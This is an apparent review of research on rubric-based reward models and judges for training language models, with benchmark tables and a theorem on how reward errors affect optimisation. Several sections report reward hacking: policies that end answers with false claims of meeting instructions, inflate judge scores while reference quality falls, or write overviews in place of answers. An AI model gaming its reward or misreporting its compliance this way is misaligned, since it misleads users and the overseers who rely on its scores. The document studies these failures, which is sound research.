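Liu and colleagues also used Rubric-RM to train a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the judge labels pairs of answers and the policy learns directly from them. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use a model to compare the policy's answers with another system's.

| Source of the preference labels | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval |
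|---|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 41.0 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 47.9 |
| Checklists by Viswanathan and colleagues | 78.6 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 48.6 |

Rubric-RM has the highest score in two of the three columns, though it leads Skywork by less than a point in the last. When Liu and colleagues re-ran the checklist-trained model on InFoBench, it scored 81.5 instead of the published 84.1, which would put Rubric-RM ahead there too. On HealthBench, a version of Rubric-RM trained on science data raised the policy's score from 21.6 to 23.8, while RM-R1-7B raised it to 22.7.

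The last column does not show that the results on style were mixed. The Rubric-RM policy gained 10.3 points on the version of Arena-Hard that corrects for formatting and length, compared with 1.6 on the plain version, as one would hope with a judge that gives no credit for presentation. On AlpacaEval, however, the policy gained 13.5 points on the plain version but only 5.1 after a correction for length. Some of that gain probably came from writing longer answers, which weakens the claim that rubrics curb overlong answers.

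These experiments give the policy little opportunity to exploit the judge, because it learns from one batch of labelled pairs and cannot try new answers and adjust to the judge's verdicts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly offline training like this, and that online training remains an open question.

### What the labels pass on

For science and medicine, the filter checks rubrics against labels from two reward models, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a check against human preferences. If one of these models has a slight bias towards long answers, the longer answer will tend to be the chosen one, and GPT-4.1-Mini, which has to explain why it is better, may write a principle about thoroughness. The judge then applies the principle, picks the longer answer and matches the label, so the rubric passes and the bias in a holistic score becomes a written criterion.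 The filter would remove a rubric that corrected the bias, because it would lead to the other answer. Liu and colleagues accept that their rubrics may reflect such biases. The problem should be smallest for the instructions that programs checked, since those labels don't depend on anyone's taste.

Liu and Wang (2026), who had both worked on *OpenRubrics*, argue in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that comparing two answers can hide requirements that both meet or both miss. For example, if neither of two answers about a sprained ankle recommends an unsafe dose of painkillers, comparing them gives no reason to add a criterion about doses.

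### Rubric-ARM

Rubric-RM's two halves learn separately, and each imitates examples without ever finding out whether its rubrics lead to correct verdicts. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, have many of the same authors and train the halves against a shared goal. Their system, Rubric-ARM, starts with the same sort of fine-tuning on synthetic rubrics and verdicts. It then alternates between two phases of GRPO:

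1. **The judge learns.** The rubric generator stays fixed and writes one rubric per preference pair. The judge earns a point for a verdict that matches the label, plus a format reward for addressing every criterion before it decides.
2. **The rubric generator learns.** The judge stays fixed. The generator writes several rubrics for a prompt, and each earns 1 if the judge then picks the labelled answer and 0 if it doesn't.

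Xu and colleagues repeat this cycle three times. They put the judge first because the generator's training signal is noisier. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge is right given a rubric $r$, and let $u_j$ and $u_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the judge's output and of the rubric. The variances of the two gradient estimates are

$$V_{\text{judge}} = p(1-p)\lVert u_j\rVert^2, \qquad V_{\text{generator}} = \mathbb{E}_r\big[p(1-p)\lVert u_r\rVert^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r(p\,u_r).$$

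The judge's variance and the generator's variance both contain a term that arises because the verdict is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The generator's has a second term because different rubrics push the update in different directions. Xu and colleagues prove that the generator's variance is larger, provided its gradients aren't too small compared with the judge's. This makes it plausible that the judge should be trained first, but the better evidence is that accuracy fell from 74.8 to 72.4 when they trained the generator first. Removing the format reward lowered accuracy to 72.6. In both cases, about 70% or more of the loss comes from one of the ten benchmarks, the test of precise instruction following.

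Rubric-ARM's score of 74.8 is 4.7 points above Rubric-RM's on the same benchmarks, and using five votes raises it to 76.2. Both scores put the 8-billion-parameter system slightly ahead of the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1, which scores 74.0. Rubric-ARM is also less sensitive to the order of the two answers, which Xu and colleagues shuffled during training. Reversing the order changed its accuracy by 1.3 points on average, compared with 2.5 for Rubric-RM and 22.1 for RRM-7B.

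After DPO with Rubric-ARM, the policy scored 80.4 on IFEval and 51.7 on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and several rounds of DPO raised these scores to 80.8 and 53.4. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy online, which requires a numerical reward for each answer. The policy generates one reference answer by always choosing the most likely next word, and the judge compares each sampled answer with it twice, once in each order. The reward is the fraction of these comparisons that the sampled answer wins (0, 0.5 or 1). Training with this reward raised the policy's average across instruction-following and preference tests from 46.8 to 55.4, while training with RM-R1 raised it to 52.3.

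### Whether the rubrics deserve the credit

Independent tests were less favourable. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran Rubric-ARM's judge with and without the rubrics that its own generator writes. The judge was more accurate without them, scoring 85.5% rather than 79.4% on RewardBench and 62.0% rather than 60.8% on the harder RewardBench 2. Adding Rubric-RM's rubrics to an untuned Qwen3-8B judge lowered its accuracy from 82.4% to 75.1% on RewardBench and from 57.0% to 51.3% on RewardBench 2. Yue and colleagues propose a rival method, so they had some interest in this result, but most of the gaps are large. They suggest that training improved the judge more than it improved the rubrics.

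Much of the loss was on safety questions, which neither *OpenRubrics* nor Xu and colleagues had included in their averages. With Rubric-RM's rubrics, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 86.4% to 65.6% on RewardBench's safety pairs but rose from 30.0% to 37.8% on precise instruction following. These changes may both have happened because the generator turns whatever the user requests into hard rules. If the request is harmful, the first rule may be to fulfil it, and a correct refusal fails.

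*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports an even wider gap on three general benchmarks, where Rubric-ARM averaged 68.1, compared with 87.0 for a judge without rubrics and 90.3 for a Skywork reward model that gives a single score. The judges are different models, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the rubrics.

Yue and colleagues blame the failures on generators that are given only the prompt and so cannot predict how the answers will differ. Liu and Wang argue nearly the opposite, that these generators learned from particular answers and should have reasoned from the task. They trained a generator to reason from the task and compared it with the two older ones on the chat prompts of *RubricBench*, which come with expert-written rubrics. "Coverage" is the share of the experts' criteria that the generator found, and "precision" is the share of the generator's criteria that matched one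 of the experts'.

| Rubric generator | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 28.9 | 20.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Liu and Wang, from the task alone | 31.1 | 37.5 |

If contrast mainly caused omissions, removing it should have raised coverage, but coverage barely changed. Precision improved, though some of the gain may be due to a newer base model and a stronger teacher. All three generators miss more than two thirds of what the experts wrote.

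Rubric-ARM's coverage is lower than Rubric-RM's even though its verdicts are more accurate. Liu and Wang found a clearer example when they applied reinforcement learning to their own generator, again rewarding verdicts that match the label. Average accuracy rose from 68.1 to 69.1, while coverage on chat prompts fell from 31.1% to 27.4% and precision from 37.5% to 29.3%. On instruction-following prompts, generic qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. This happened because the generator gets no reward for a rule that doesn't separate the two answers, such as a rule about Spanish when both are in Spanish. But a policy in training may well answer in English, and then the rule would matter.

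### When a policy trains against the judge

Liu and Wang also tested the two older systems in online training, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each as the reward. Rubric-ARM was the more accurate judge on their benchmarks, at 66.3% versus 63.9% for Rubric-RM, but it produced the worse policy.

| | Before training | Trained on Rubric-RM | Trained on Rubric-ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 52.9 | 56.0 | 62.0 |
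| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 53.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| IFEval, strict, whole prompt | 72.1 | 75.0 | 63.4 |
| IFEval answers that claim compliance (of 541) | 1 | 1 | 56 |

After training on Rubric-ARM, the policy ended 133 of its 541 IFEval answers with a summary or self-assessment, up from 10 before training, and 56 of these explicitly stated that the answer met the requirements. A preference score rose by nine points, while a program that checks whether answers follow the instructions found more violations. Liu and Wang call the pattern consistent with reward hacking, and it fits the definition closely. IFEval's loose score, which allows extra lines at the start or end of an answer, rose slightly, from 74.5 to 75.4, so the closing self-assessments themselves may have caused some of the violations.

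This conflicts with the results of Xu and colleagues, who trained the same policy on Rubric-ARM with GRPO and saw the strict IFEval score rise from 72.5 to 76.2. The training prompts or run lengths may have differed. But if training with the same judge can produce either result, the judge's benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

Part of the weakness is that Rubric-ARM's judge can only read answers and cannot run code to check them. In one test, the user wanted the letter p to appear at least 15 times. Rubric-ARM wrote a correct rule for this, but in all six trials its judge preferred an answer with 13 p's to one with 16. Liu and Wang let their judge run a short program to count such things, and an answer's claim to comply cannot change the count. Training policies with this judge raised the strict IFEval score to 76.0, and at most 2 of the 541 answers claimed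 compliance.

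## Why do errors among the best answers matter most?

A judge's benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness in training, partly because a benchmark counts every pair of answers equally, while training moves the policy towards the answers that score highest. The judge is soon comparing mostly high-scoring answers, and its mistakes about the rest hardly matter. The main argument that rubrics can reduce over-optimisation, made in *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is based on this observation. The paper proves a theorem about which reward errors do the most damage, and uses it to design rubrics that separate excellent answers from very good ones.

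### How training weights errors

The theorem concerns the standard training objective, in which the policy maximises its expected proxy reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $r$ the proxy reward. A smaller $\beta$ means harder optimisation. At $\beta = 0.02$, an answer with a proxy reward of 1.0 gains a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, over an answer with a reward of 0.9.

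Zhang and colleagues describe the proxy's errors with a map $f$ from the true reward $r^*$ to the proxy reward $r = f(r^*)$. They assume that the true rewards of the starting model's answers are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, which amounts to measuring each answer by its percentile. They also assume that $f$ preserves this distribution, so it can reorder the answers but can't bunch their rewards together.

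Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, because shuffling the scores among the answers leaves the set of scores unchanged. A good proxy and a bad one therefore move the policy equally far from the starting model, and only the errors in $f$ affect how good the resulting policy is. Its win rate, the chance that its answer beats one from the starting model, is

$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}.$$

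Here $u$ is a proxy reward and $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of the answer that receives it. The weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially with $u$, so the answers with the highest proxy rewards count the most.

The formula gives the following win rates for four proxies. The starting model's own win rate is 0.50.

| Proxy | $\beta = 0.2$ (KL 0.65) | $\beta = 0.02$ (KL 2.91) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.81 | 0.98 |
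| Bottom half in reverse order | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Top half in reverse order | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Worst 2% of answers placed above all the others, which stay in the right order | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The $\beta = 0.02$ column is easy to check by hand. At this setting the policy's answers fall short of the maximum proxy reward by 0.02 on average, so their average true quality is 0.98 if the proxy is correct. If the proxy reverses the top half, an answer in that half with proxy reward $u$ has a true quality of $1.5 - u$, so the average drops to $1.5 - 0.98 = 0.52$. Reversing the bottom half has no visible effect on the average because the policy produces an answer from that half about once in 70 billion attempts.

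When the proxy ranks the top half of answers in reverse order, the win rate rises from 0.50 to a peak of about 0.63 near $\beta = 0.22$ and then falls back towards 0.50. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with learned reward models. A proxy can misjudge most answers and still work well. Zhang and colleagues find that ranking just the top 10% correctly brings the win rate close to the optimum at a moderate KL divergence.

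They conclude that a reward can guide training if it ranks high-quality answers accurately. The last row of the table, which is not one of their cases, suggests that the reward must also keep bad answers out of the top. The proxy in that row never misranks two good answers, yet the policy ends up worse than it started, because the exponential weight falls on answers with a high proxy reward, whatever their true quality. For a rubric, a bad answer that meets every criterion is therefore a much more serious problem than confusion between two good ones.

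### What the theorem leaves out

In the theorem, $f$ depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same proxy reward, and the policy can't gain by inflating a separate feature such as length. A real judge might prefer the longer answer, and the policy could then raise its reward by padding. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) covers this case by splitting the reward into a true part and a spurious part. The spurious part tilts the policy further, by an amount that depends on how that part varies among answers of the same true quality. In one of the paper's examples, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive on the training data.

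The theorem also excludes heavy-tailed errors, where a few answers get hugely inflated scores. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) cites recent studies suggesting that a KL penalty can fail in this case. Such errors are probably less of a worry for rubrics than for learned reward models, since a rubric reward can't exceed 1.

Ties are more relevant to rubrics, and the theorem excludes them too. If a rubric gave the top half of answers the same score, hard optimisation would raise the win rate to 0.75 and no further. So ties alone would stop the policy improving but wouldn't make it worse.

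### Refinement through differentiation

Excellent answers are rare in the starting model's output, so Zhang and colleagues take them from stronger models. But a reward model trained on such answers may learn to recognise the stronger model's style. They argue that rubrics largely avoid this because they score only what their criteria mention. For the same reason, however, a rubric can easily give a great answer and an excellent one the same score.

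Their method for breaking such ties is called refinement through differentiation. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone, with weights from 1 to 3. Each round of refinement then has two steps:

1. **Select.** A judge scores all the candidate answers with the current rubric and picks out the top two.
2. **Separate.** GPT-4.1 reads the prompt, the rubric and both answers, and rewrites the rubric to tell them apart. It can add, reword, split or delete criteria.

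As in RubricHub's difficulty stage, the instructions don't label either answer as better, which leaves that decision to GPT-4.1.

In one published example, a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye now has chills and double vision. The likely diagnosis is cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes. Two answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro give this diagnosis and call it an emergency, and each scores 18 out of 20 on the initial rubric. After the rubric is refined, Answer A scores 25 out of 27 and Answer B scores 22. Answer A gets two points for saying urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis and one for noting that other cranial nerves may be affected.

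The imaging criterion is good because it asks for a specific and important clinical step, but the scores are less convincing. As printed, Answer A mentions neither the other cranial nerves nor the pain in the corner of the eye, but it gets credit for both. The paper may have shortened the answers for publication. If it didn't, correcting those two verdicts would put Answer B ahead, 22 points to 21. When answers are this close in quality, one or two mistakes by the judge can reverse the result.

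Zhang and colleagues also compared the changes GPT-4.1 made to rubrics after reading "great" answers, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with those it made after reading "good" answers, from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Great answers more often led it to break a complex criterion into parts (56% of such changes) or tighten standards of evidence (55%). Good answers more often led it to add penalties and prohibitions (57%) or correct errors in the rubric (67%). Most of these differences are small, but they suggest a trade-off, because penalties can help keep bad answers from scoring well, and refinement on great answers produces slightly fewer penalties.

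### What refinement achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini to grade answers against the rubrics. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model that reasons before it answers. The table gives win rates against Qwen3-8B in per cent, and scores out of 100 on HealthBench and the finance part of PRBench, a benchmark whose rubrics come from professionals. The general prompts are a hand-picked set that excludes creative writing and questions without an objectively better answer.

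| Training | General | Health | HealthBench | Finance | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 10.8 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 17.4 |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 35.9 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 22.2 |
| Initial rubrics | 31.3 | 21.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 26.9 |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 28.4 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 33.5 | 48.9 | 29.6 |
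| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 30.2 |

Refining the rubrics with four great and diverse pairs raised the win rate in health from 21.7% to 34.4% and the HealthBench score by five points. The initial rubrics, written from the prompt alone, did worse than simple imitation on general and health prompts.

The evidence is stronger for some ingredients than for others. A great pair beat a good pair in every column, as the theorem would suggest. Going from one great pair to four raised every score again, most of all the finance win rate. No run used four good pairs, however, so some of this gain may come from revising the rubric more often. For the diverse pairs, Zhang and colleagues drew candidates from 16 models, which added three points to the health win rate and one or less to the other two. The benefit of diversity is uncertain because the health test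 has 1,000 prompts, which puts the sampling error of each win rate at roughly 1.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences, separately for strong and weak answers. Great pairs improved agreement more on strong answers, and good pairs improved it more on weak ones. This supports their explanation of why the great pairs produced better policies. But even the best rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the pairs of strong answers. Ties counted as errors, so this isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but the rubrics are still far less accurate on the best answers than the theorem requires.

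### Longer training

Final scores after a fixed amount of training can't show over-optimisation, so Zhang and colleagues also ran longer training in health and finance. They report that refining rubrics with better and more diverse answers mitigated over-optimisation, compared with the initial rubrics and those refined on a single pair. This is the paper's most direct evidence that a rubric's design affects how much optimisation it can withstand. But it only compares rubrics with each other, so it doesn't show that rubrics in general resist over-optimisation.

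The theorem only partly explains the result. Zhang and colleagues justify refinement as a way to break ties, but in their model ties would only cause a plateau. GRPO probably provides the link, because it magnifies small differences in reward. Once every answer in a group meets the criteria that matter, those differences come largely from the judge's mistakes. A rubric that still separates good answers on substance would delay the point at which those mistakes dominate the training signal.

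### Comparison with learned reward models

An appendix compares the rubrics with ordinary reward models on the health prompts. Zhang and colleagues generated two answers to each of the 5,000 training prompts, had GPT-4.1 label the better one, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the labels. They trained one version on the policy's own answers, another on Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and a third on both.

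| Training data for the reward model | Health win rate (%) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own answers | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| Both | 30.7 | 30.3 |

Training on the stronger model's answers alone made the reward model less useful. Adding them to the policy's own answers raised the win rate by four points but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues think the extra data taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to a judge, not real medical ability. Refinement raised both measures, which is some evidence that the rubrics captured more of the substance.

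An ordinary reward model beat the initial rubrics, with a win rate of 26.8% against 21.7%, and did about as well as rubrics refined on one great pair. Written criteria therefore outperformed a learned score only after several rounds of refinement. Even then, rubrics refined on four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro had a win rate of 31.4%, barely above the 30.7% of a reward model that was also given Gemini's answers. The difference was clearer on HealthBench, at 33.5 against 30.3.

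The comparison also favours rubrics in some ways. GPT-4.1 wrote them and GPT-4.1-mini applied them, while the reward model was a much smaller, older model trained for ten passes over a small dataset, and it may have overfitted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other teams have trained successful reward models on stronger models' answers, using up to 20 million examples. They argue that rubrics need far less data, which matters in specialised fields such as medicine. That conclusion is reasonable given these results, but a claim about over-optimisation would need more evidence, because the reward models in this comparison were used to train policies for only the usual two epochs, not the longer runs.

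### GPT-4.1 as both author and examiner

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, refined them and judged the final answers. Zhang and colleagues chose to use one model throughout, following Gao and colleagues' use of a single gold model. If one model wrote the rubrics and another judged the answers, a policy could do badly because the two models' standards differed, even if the rubric had no flaw. Using the same model for both gives every rubric the same advantage, so the comparison between good and great pairs is fairly clean.

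The win rates treat GPT-4.1's preferences as "true quality". Suppose GPT-4.1 overrates answers that list many possible diagnoses. It may write criteria that reward such lists, the policy will learn to produce them, and GPT-4.1 will then prefer the policy's answers. The proxy reward and the measured quality will rise together, so the experiment can't detect the problem. Each round of refinement could also add more of GPT-4.1's preferences to the rubric, which could account for part of the gain from four rounds.

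Judges can still favour their own answers when they grade with a rubric. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on criteria that a program could verify. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written the answer. On HealthBench, this bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that removing the rubric did not weaken judges' preference for their own medical answers.

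These findings apply only indirectly here, because GPT-4.1 was judging answers from two Qwen models, not its own. But the diverse pool of 16 models included six from OpenAI, one of which was GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 judged which of two excellent answers was better, one may have been its own, and the new criteria could then have pushed the policy towards GPT-4.1's style.

Experts wrote the criteria for the two professional benchmarks without reference to GPT-4.1's preferences. Refinement improved both scores, so the gains are unlikely to reflect only those preferences. But both benchmarks grade with rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote *Chasing the Tail*, later addressed both concerns by using judges from three companies and having strong judges compare the answers without a rubric.

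## How do rubric rewards compare with holistic scores in training?

A fair comparison trains the same policy on the same prompts twice, once with a rubric reward and once with a holistic score. Zhang and colleagues did this on a small scale and found that an ordinary reward model beat their initial rubrics. Rubrics did better in two larger studies, but the margins depend a lot on what else the judge was given and on how the benchmark grades answers. Both studies measure only how good the policy is when training ends. There is much less evidence on how long each reward can withstand optimisation.

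### Rubrics against ratings from the same judge

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under each of several rewards, all judged by GPT-4o-mini. The rewards were the two 1-to-10 ratings (with and without a reference answer), the fixed list of four criteria, and a separate rubric for each prompt. The researchers tested the medical models on HealthBench and the science models on GPQA-Diamond.

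The abstract of the version Gunjal and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference claims relative gains over the ratings of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The paper shows the absolute scores in a chart. The website Papernotes, in a summary of the conference paper by Gunjal and colleagues, lists them as follows:

| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | 7.7 | 31.7 |
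| Rating of the answer alone | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| Rating alongside a reference answer | 28.9 | 36.5 |
| Fixed list of four criteria | 12.5 | 31.7 |
| Rubric per prompt, explicit aggregation | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| Rubric per prompt, implicit aggregation | 31.2 | 37.6 |

These second-hand numbers need some caution because they imply gains of 22% and 8% over the plain rating, which don't match the headline. The 31% may come from another version of the results, or from one of the five aspects of quality shown in the chart. If the summary is right, the absolute gains are about six points on HealthBench and three on GPQA-Diamond. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so three points is five or six questions.

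Implicit aggregation, the best variant, is also the closest to a holistic score, because the judge still gives a single mark. Explicit aggregation, the usual rubric reward, beat the rating that used a reference answer by only 0.8 points on HealthBench and 0.4 on GPQA-Diamond. The fixed list did far worse than either rating, so splitting a score into criteria isn't enough to improve it. One possible reason is that four equally weighted yes-or-no verdicts allow only five different rewards, which would leave many answers tied.

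The benefit seems to come from the information in the rubric, some of which a reference answer also supplies. Gunjal and colleagues also included the ratings in their smaller HealthBench experiment on reference answers, which makes it possible to separate the rubric's effect from the reference answer's. In the rubric row below, the model that wrote the rubric saw the reference answer, while in the rating row the judge saw it.

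| HealthBench score (%) | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1-to-10 rating | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Rubric, implicit aggregation | 32.0 | 35.9 |

A rubric adds 8.1 points over a holistic score when no reference answer is available and 4.2 points when one is. Giving the holistic judge a reference answer helps about as much as giving it a rubric written without one. Where reference answers exist, the fairest estimate of a rubric's benefit is therefore about four points, a 13% relative gain.

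#### Judge size

Gunjal and colleagues also claim that rubrics help smaller judges most and make the results less dependent on the judge. They trained the same policy with four judges, using synthetic medical rubrics:

| Judge | Rubric (%) | Rating (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2 | 25.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 25.0 | 24.9 | 0.1 |
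| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.7 | 22.0 | 4.7 |

The smallest judge, with 7 billion parameters, gained the most from rubrics, but the gap between rubrics and ratings nearly vanishes with the next smallest, so there's no steady trend with judge size. The claim that rubrics are more consistent also depends on the smallest judge. Rubric scores span 2.9 points across judges and rating scores span 3.4, but without the smallest judge the rating scores would span only half a point.

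A separate test of the judges also supports the claim about size. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved and had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each. Rubrics helped every judge pick the approved answer more often, and the smaller judges improved most. But the flaws in the worse versions were deliberate, and the test did not include a policy learning to produce answers that the judge would overrate.

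#### When the benchmark uses rubrics too

HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which may favour the rubric-trained policies over those trained on ratings. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so anything the policy had learned about that judge's weaknesses would also have raised its test score. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so its smaller gain is more reliable evidence.

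*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that rubric scores can be misleading. On medical questions, a policy trained on a rubric sum improved on criteria about coverage but got worse on criteria written by physicians, with the same judge grading the same answers. Judges from two model families then compared the answers without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. The judges disagreed on which model was better at science questions, but both preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing.

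### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues varied only the source of the preference labels. They sampled two answers per instruction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, together with the checking programs, scored each answer on every checklist item, and the answer with the higher weighted average was labelled as better. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on these with DPO.

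For the baselines, they labelled pairs with two learned reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, and kept the 40% of pairs with the largest score gap. They also tested the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. In one baseline, the judge gave an overall score from 0 to 100, again averaged over 25 samples. In another, borrowed from the UltraFeedback dataset, it rated four general qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, from 1 to 5.

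The table shows the results on all five benchmarks. FollowBench, which was not in the comparison with Rubric-RM, tests instructions with up to five levels of constraints. An answer counts towards the FollowBench score here only if it meets every constraint. The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval columns are win rates without corrections for style or length.

| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
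|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge, four general qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Judge, one overall mark | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

(The FollowBench score for the four general qualities may be a misprint. The paper's figures for the five levels average 70.1, and three of them are identical to those for the overall mark.)

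Checklists were the only source of labels that improved the policy on every benchmark, but the title's claim that they are better than reward models is too broad. Training with the Skywork reward model gave higher scores than training with checklists, by half a point on Arena-Hard and by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval (4.4 after correcting for length). Checklists were better for training the policy to follow explicit constraints, where both reward models made it worse on two of the three benchmarks.

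The grading format may explain part of this pattern. InFoBench breaks each instruction into yes-or-no questions, much as a checklist does, while in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval a model picks the answer it prefers overall, much as a reward model does. Each kind of reward tends to do best on tests that resemble it. IFEval is the most neutral of the five because programs check the answers. Checklists beat both reward models there by 2.6 points, but Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their IFEval results vary moderately between runs.

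The comparison between the last two rows is stronger evidence because the judge is the same model in both. Training with its checklist scores produced a policy that was 3.4 to 8 points better on every benchmark, while training with its single overall scores left the policy worse than before on all five. In the Spanish translation example, the judge without a checklist gave the jumbled string 100, the same score as a correct answer. Programs can't account for the whole difference, because the FollowBench score without them was still 73.8. The general requirement added to every checklist may have contributed.

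Accuracy on fixed pairs also doesn't predict these results. On RewardBench, checklist scores were right on 71.4% of the safety pairs and 88.5% of the reasoning pairs, compared with 93.0% and 98.1% for Skywork. But training with Skywork led to worse instruction following than training with checklist scores.

Viswanathan and colleagues describe only one kind of reward hacking in their own training runs. When trained with checklists, the model wrote overviews instead of answers, which led them to add the general requirement. They note that researchers had met a similar problem in 2023 with a reward model that takes written instructions, and had also added general instructions by hand. This remedy brings back some of the broad judgement that checklists were supposed to replace. The problem appeared even under DPO, which gives a policy little opportunity to exploit the judge.

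### Why the better score may not be the safer reward

These benchmark results don't show which reward would be hacked first. For illustration, suppose the reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, described both kinds of reward. Let the rubric have $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and the holistic score $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The rubric would then improve the policy faster at first but stop improving it sooner.

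At $d = 2$ the rubric-trained policy is ahead, with a true gain of 2.61 against 2.31 for the policy trained on holistic scores. The two are level at $d \approx 2.7$, where the rubric-trained policy peaks. By $d \approx 7.4$ the holistic-trained policy has reached its peak of 3.69, and the rubric-trained policy has lost its entire gain. A study that stopped at $d = 2$ would correctly find that rubrics performed better up to that point, but it would be wrong to conclude that they resist reward hacking better. If the values for the two rewards were swapped, the same study would underrate rubrics.

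To measure resistance to reward hacking, researchers have to train both policies well past the usual stopping point and track an independent reference score throughout. They also have to compare the policies after equal amounts of optimisation, for example at equal KL divergence, because one reward may move its policy faster.

### Longer training against holistic judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran an experiment of this kind, mostly on holistic scores. Like Gao and colleagues, they used one strong model as the reference judge, in this case OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. They then used GRPO to train three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps, and scored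 the policies during training with both the training judge and the reference judge.

Some of the judges gave a score immediately, and the others reasoned in text first. All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger training judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty. A non-reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers led to the same outcome.

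#### Adding rubrics

Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether rubrics would help. The reference judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge was given the rubric both while it learned to grade and while it supplied rewards. The table shows how well its grades agreed with the reference judge's, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| 14-billion-parameter judge | Without rubrics | With rubrics |
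|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.7 | 60.9 |
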